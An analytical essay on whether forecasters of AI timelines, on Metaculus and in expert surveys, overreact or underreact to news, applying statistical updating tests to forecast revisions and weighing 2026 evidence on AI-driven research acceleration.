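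A less obvious test compares how much a forecaster moves with how much more certain they become. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that for a rational forecaster:

expected sum of squared changes in *p* = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

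Their example is a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and keeps estimating the chance of two heads.

| Tosses | Chance of this sequence | Estimates of two heads | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, then either | 1/2 | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 × 0.75 at the start to zero at the end. Too much movement for the certainty gained suggests overreaction, and too little suggests underreaction, though other biases can produce the same imbalances. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on a large sports-betting market passed the test.

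The regression test uses outcomes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, study whether forecasters' revisions predict their remaining errors:

outcome − new forecast = *a* + *b* × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

A positive *b* means forecasters tend to revise too little (underreaction), and a negative *b* means they tend to revise too much. Suppose a crowd moves its date for some milestone from 2040 to 2030, a revision of −10 years, and the milestone arrives in 2027. The remaining error is −3 years, so this case points to a *b* of 0.3. If the milestone arrives in 2034 instead, the error is +4 years, which points to a *b* of −0.4. A real estimate of *b* needs many such cases, because a single error can be due to chance.

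The answer can also differ between a group and its members. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran this regression on 22 series of economic and financial forecasts in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). Individual forecasters mostly overreacted, but the average forecast mostly underreacted. Their explanation is that each person overreacts to what they have noticed and doesn't react at all to what only others have noticed.

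A crowd forecast can move too little even when everyone who updates moves too far. Suppose every member of a crowd expects AI to score 50% on a benchmark, and a new result justifies raising that to 60%. If a quarter of them notice the result and move to 65%, the average rises only to 53.75% and the median stays at 50%. This could easily happen on Metaculus, which reports a median and keeps forecasts that people haven't revisited.

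Forecasters may also overreact to some news and underreact to other news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A group's bias may change over time, too. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* disputes the assumption that the slopes in such regressions stay constant. AI forecasters could therefore have underreacted in 2022 and overreacted in 2023, and a single slope for the whole period would hide both errors.

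### What the AI forecasts can support

| Test | What it needs | Long-range AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Successive revisions | A long series from a stable group | ESPAI has three revisions, from changing samples. Metaculus has years of daily readings, but its users changed a lot before mid-2025. |
| Movement against uncertainty | A stream of probabilities with a lot of movement | Metaculus distributions could supply probabilities for fixed years. ESPAI and LEAP have too few rounds. |
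| Error on revision | Many revised forecasts with known outcomes | None of the long-range dates has resolved. |
| Individuals against the group | The same, with each person's history | LEAP may supply this for short-range questions. |

Augenblick and Rabin advise using their test only when the total movement in a dataset is at least 3. A change of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to that total, so reaching 3 would take 300 such changes. The test can also show that one person's probabilities swing so much that they are almost certainly irrational, but it can't prove from one person's small changes that they moved too little.

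Date forecasts are even harder to test than probability forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. The test works for dates only if forecasters also report that spread. Metaculus publishes quartiles, which partly show it, but most of the quoted readings give only a median.

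A regression on the ESPAI dates for human-level machines (HLMI) would have two or three data points and no outcomes. With only two points, a straight line always fits exactly, so the regression would give no estimate of its error. The thousands of daily changes on a Metaculus question are not much better. They all share one outcome, so if the event happens surprisingly late for reasons nobody could have foreseen, all the errors will be in the same direction. Bordalo and colleagues could run their regressions because about 40 forecasters at a time had been predicting quarterly figures for decades, and each quarter brought a new outcome.

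### What should happen to a date when nothing happens

Before anyone can call a revision too small or too large, they need to know what the date should have done without any news. The simplest case is an event with the same chance of arriving every year. If that chance is *h*, the median wait *m* satisfies:

(1 − *h*)^*m* = 1/2

If the yearly chance of the event is constant, a median wait of two years implies a 29% chance each year, and a median wait of ten years implies 7%. In both cases, a year without the event leaves the median wait unchanged, so the median year moves one year later.

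This is consistent with the rule against predictable drift. For the forecaster with a two-year wait, the probability that the event happens by the original median date starts at 50%. After one year, there is a 29% chance that the event has happened, which raises the probability to 100%, and a 71% chance that it hasn't, which lowers the probability to 29%. The average is 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.29, or 50%, so the probability has no expected drift. However, a question stays open only if the event hasn't happened, so anyone who studies only open questions will see dates slip later and may mistake this for forecasters admitting an error.

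The table applies this case to the two Metaculus questions from 24 March 2023 to 26 July 2026, a period of 3.3 years.

| Question | March 2023 | July 2026, if no news | July 2026, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | about mid-2025, 2.3 years away | late 2028 | August 2028, 2.1 years away |
| First general AI system | about 2033, ten years away | about 2036 | October 2032, 6.2 years away |

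The forecast date for weakly general AI moved more than three years later, almost exactly as in the no-news case, so the move isn't evidence that forecasters became more pessimistic. The date for the first general AI system hardly changed, which was a real shortening of almost four years compared with the no-news case.

A constant yearly chance is only one possible starting assumption. A forecaster who was certain that the first general AI system would arrive between 2030 and 2036 would have had no reason to change the date by July 2026, so an unchanged date would not show any shortening. The surveyed researchers' forecasts of HLMI are closer to this case. In 2022 they gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, so fourteen months without it should have moved their median later by less than a year. Almost all of the 13-year shift that followed was therefore a reaction to something other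 than the passage of time.

A forecaster who doesn't know the yearly chance of an event should push back the predicted date by more than a year for each year that passes without it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of weakly general AI arriving is equally likely to be 50% or 5%. Their median wait is about three years. If three years pass without it, the 5% figure becomes much more likely to be right, and the median wait grows to about 11 years. Metaculus users must have been unsure of the yearly chance, so it may have taken a fair amount of encouraging news to keep their median wait at two years.

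### The forecast for Halloween 2023

People sometimes assume that a steady fall in forecast dates will continue. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* records straight-line fits that put the first general AI system in October 2025 or on 31 October 2023.

The Halloween 2023 date comes from extrapolating the trend in forecasts. In March 2023, the forecast arrival of general AI was about ten years away, and that date had been moving 16 years earlier per calendar year. Since the calendar also advances a year each year, the gap would close at 17 years per year. A ten-year gap would then close in 0.59 years, or about seven months, which is late October when counted from late March. By the following spring, the same trend would have put the arrival several years in the past.

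The fit treated a run of news as a lasting trend. The 2022 forecasts moved earlier because forecasters saw models they hadn't expected, and there was no reason to expect surprises to continue at the same rate. If there had been, forecasters could have moved to the final date immediately, an argument that a commenter on the same post called "update all the way". A person who expects to hold an earlier date next year should usually hold it now, but only if the next moves are predictable, and these weren't. More than three years later, the forecast for the first general AI system was still October 2032.

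A rational forecast of AI performance can extend a measured trend, because benchmark scores or task lengths can keep rising steadily as companies keep investing in what drives them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, simple trend extrapolation even beat individual participants across the XPT questions that have resolved. But a forecast date should already include the expected trend in performance, so extrapolating the shift toward earlier dates counts that trend twice.

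### The case that forecasters moved too little

Surveyed researchers are the group most likely to have underreacted. Their date for HLMI moved earlier with each new ESPAI round, by 1 year, then 13, then 5. If they had taken all the available news into account by October 2023, nobody could have predicted the direction of the next revision, and the passing of time would have pushed the date slightly later.

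But three moves in the same direction are weak evidence. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would agree a quarter of the time. The first move was also too small to count for much. New developments could fully explain the five-year revision, since o1 and fourteen months of other releases came between the two rounds. ESPAI also samples different people each time, so it can't show whether the same researchers kept revising in one direction.

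The answers on narrow tasks are stronger evidence of underreaction. Researchers in 2022 gave future dates for poker and simple Python programming, which AI had already mastered, so they can't have given full weight to results that were one to three years old. This fits the idea that a group moves slowly because many of its members haven't noticed the news. The group would move slowly even if the members who had noticed reacted sensibly or too strongly. After ChatGPT, researchers' dates for narrow tasks moved only a year earlier on average.

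Other groups also repeatedly underestimated benchmark progress. XPT participants did so in 2022, as did LEAP's panelists on coding in late 2025 and probably on time horizons in spring 2026. One low forecast can be bad luck, but people who know that similar forecasts have been too low should raise their own. If they keep missing in the same direction, they probably aren't raising them enough. However, the XPT and LEAP had different members and questions, and an outdated baseline explains part of the latest miss. The errors are therefore stronger evidence that forecasts stayed too low than that any particular revision was too small.

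The Metaculus question described earlier, which asked what AGI date the site's top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022, is more direct evidence about updating. When answers closed on 26 April, the median was May 2035, but the site's own median for weakly general AI had fallen to January 2032 five days earlier. On average, these users apparently expected the date to rebound by more than three years within ten weeks, reversing that much of the spring's fall. The top forecasters' date was June 2030. Some users may have left old answers unchanged, which would also be a form of underreaction.

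Some specialists may have underreacted in 2026. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded late in the year that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the result changed the minds of some experts who had thought such a speed-up was further off. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

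Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a major update after the report must have made a mistake before it. That follows only if the news was predictable, since a rational person makes large updates when news is both surprising and strong. His better evidence is that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published with the model six weeks before the report, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A reader who still expected 1.2 times had either missed that figure or distrusted a company's claims about itself. In the second case, confirmation from outsiders was a good reason to update.

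### The case that they moved too far

The best-known possible overreaction is the shift in Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI after GPT-4. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the forecast date moved from October 2027 to about mid-2025, but no system had met the criteria by mid-2025.

The fact that the question was still open in late October 2026 is weaker evidence for the slower forecast than it looks. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the question would still be open by then about 33% of the time with a median wait of 2.25 years, and about 60% of the time with the longer wait of 4.9 years from December 2022. This favours the slower forecast by a little less than two to one. The later return of the date to 2027 and beyond adds no evidence, because a forecast date should move later when the event hasn't happened. If the judges decide that an earlier model met the criteria, the evidence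 for the slower forecast will disappear.

The forecast date for the first general AI system moved more than two years later in 2025 and then three years earlier by October 2026. Forecasters might have overreacted to the disappointment with reasoning models and then had to undo the change. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also pushed back his date for automated coding in 2025 and brought it forward in 2026, though part of the first move came from correcting a model. Overreaction tends to produce reversals like these, but so does bad news one year followed by good news the next.

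There is better evidence that forecasters overreacted to small pieces of news. In April 2022, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved nine months earlier overnight without a major release. That spring and summer, researchers' date for HLMI barely moved in response to a series of important papers. Together, these cases fit the finding by Augenblick and colleagues that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but they can't confirm it because they come from different groups answering different questions.

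The AI Digest survey of early 2025 covered shorter-term questions, and its participants' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Epoch AI thinks the arguments behind that forecast were broadly right and finds the lower score slightly puzzling. It advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of the overshoot. The survey didn't collect participants' earlier forecasts, so the 7-point error doesn't show whether they had revised their views too much or too little.

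The FrontierMath question is closer to a test of revision because some people answered before OpenAI announced o3 and others answered afterwards. The earlier group's median was roughly 28.5%, about 30% below the eventual score of 40.7%, and the later group's was roughly 45%, about 10% above it. If the later group's median is what the earlier group would have forecast after the announcement, the revision was about +16 percentage points and the remaining error about −4. That would give a slope of −0.25 in the regression, a moderate overreaction. One question answered by two different groups is weak evidence, but it is more than the long-range forecasts provide.

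A few participants forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the highest possible score. The median forecast of 1.1 was still almost exactly right, so a few impossibly high forecasts don't show that a group's median has moved too far.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate progress towards research automation?

People accused of updating too little after underestimating benchmark scores can reply that, if benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is for research, a surprisingly high score is little reason to expect research automation sooner. Evidence from inside AI companies in 2026 supports this argument more strongly for work that AI does alone than for work it does with people.

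*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the writer and technologist Ramez Naam, compares benchmarks with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Over the first seven months of the year, OpenAI's models reached 80% success without human help only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on METR coding tasks that would take a person about three hours. Naam estimates about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a rule of thumb that links METR's results to a general index of AI ability. That is 16 times as long as the figure for OpenAI's research tasks. July's results on the research tasks were similar to the average for the whole period, so the gap wasn't obviously closing.

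The tasks differ, as Naam acknowledges, so a ratio of 16 is not a precise measure of how far benchmarks exaggerate. OpenAI's researchers may give their agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would keep the success rate flat despite real progress. Still, the data are a good reason not to assume that a model with a benchmark horizon of several hours can do several hours of independent research. Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion, since its AI models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

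METR measured the overall pace of improvement at Anthropic, including the work of people. According to Rodriguez, METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation and had access to internal test scores, information on how the company trains its AI, and staff. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement was that the pace had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

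METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and everything else 0.2. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) describes the 80% as an estimate of what "could be" due to AI. That wording is fair, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate.

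The investigation only partly answers the complaint about benchmarks, because its main public measure is an index of benchmark scores and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. If such tasks leave out most of what makes research difficult, the index could double while the progress that matters for automation changes much less.

METR's interviews and staff surveys avoid this limitation but have others. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance,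 not from work AI did alone, so a doubled pace is compatible with the 15 minutes of independent work at OpenAI.

The two sides disagree more about future AI progress. Naam calculates that the effect of better AI on further AI progress would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that progress to sustain itself. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, the post quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from adding unreliably to solving famous open problems within a few years.

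*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and co-authors, is less certain than either side. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls its numerical estimates very loose and a first draft. The least certain relationship in the model is how much an increase in AI ability speeds up algorithmic progress, and Naam's calculation depends most on that relationship. Cunningham and his co-authors say an acceleration might fizzle out because of shortages of data, computing power or experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

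METR's results also call into question one of Naam's premises, which Noahpinion summarises as there being no sign yet of faster AI progress. Mowshowitz says this was a defensible reading of the public models, apart from a jump with Mythos, but that it no longer holds once the unreleased models in METR's data are included. Naam wrote that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

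A forecaster who had expected research automation in ten years, assuming progress at 1.2 times the old rate, was expecting it to require 12 years of progress at the old rate. At 1.9 times the old rate, that progress would take 6.3 years, and at the ends of METR's range it would take 9.2 years or 4. METR's report therefore justifies shortening the forecast by anywhere from less than one year to six, even before allowing for further acceleration, new bottlenecks, or the chance that well-specified tasks are a poor guide to research.
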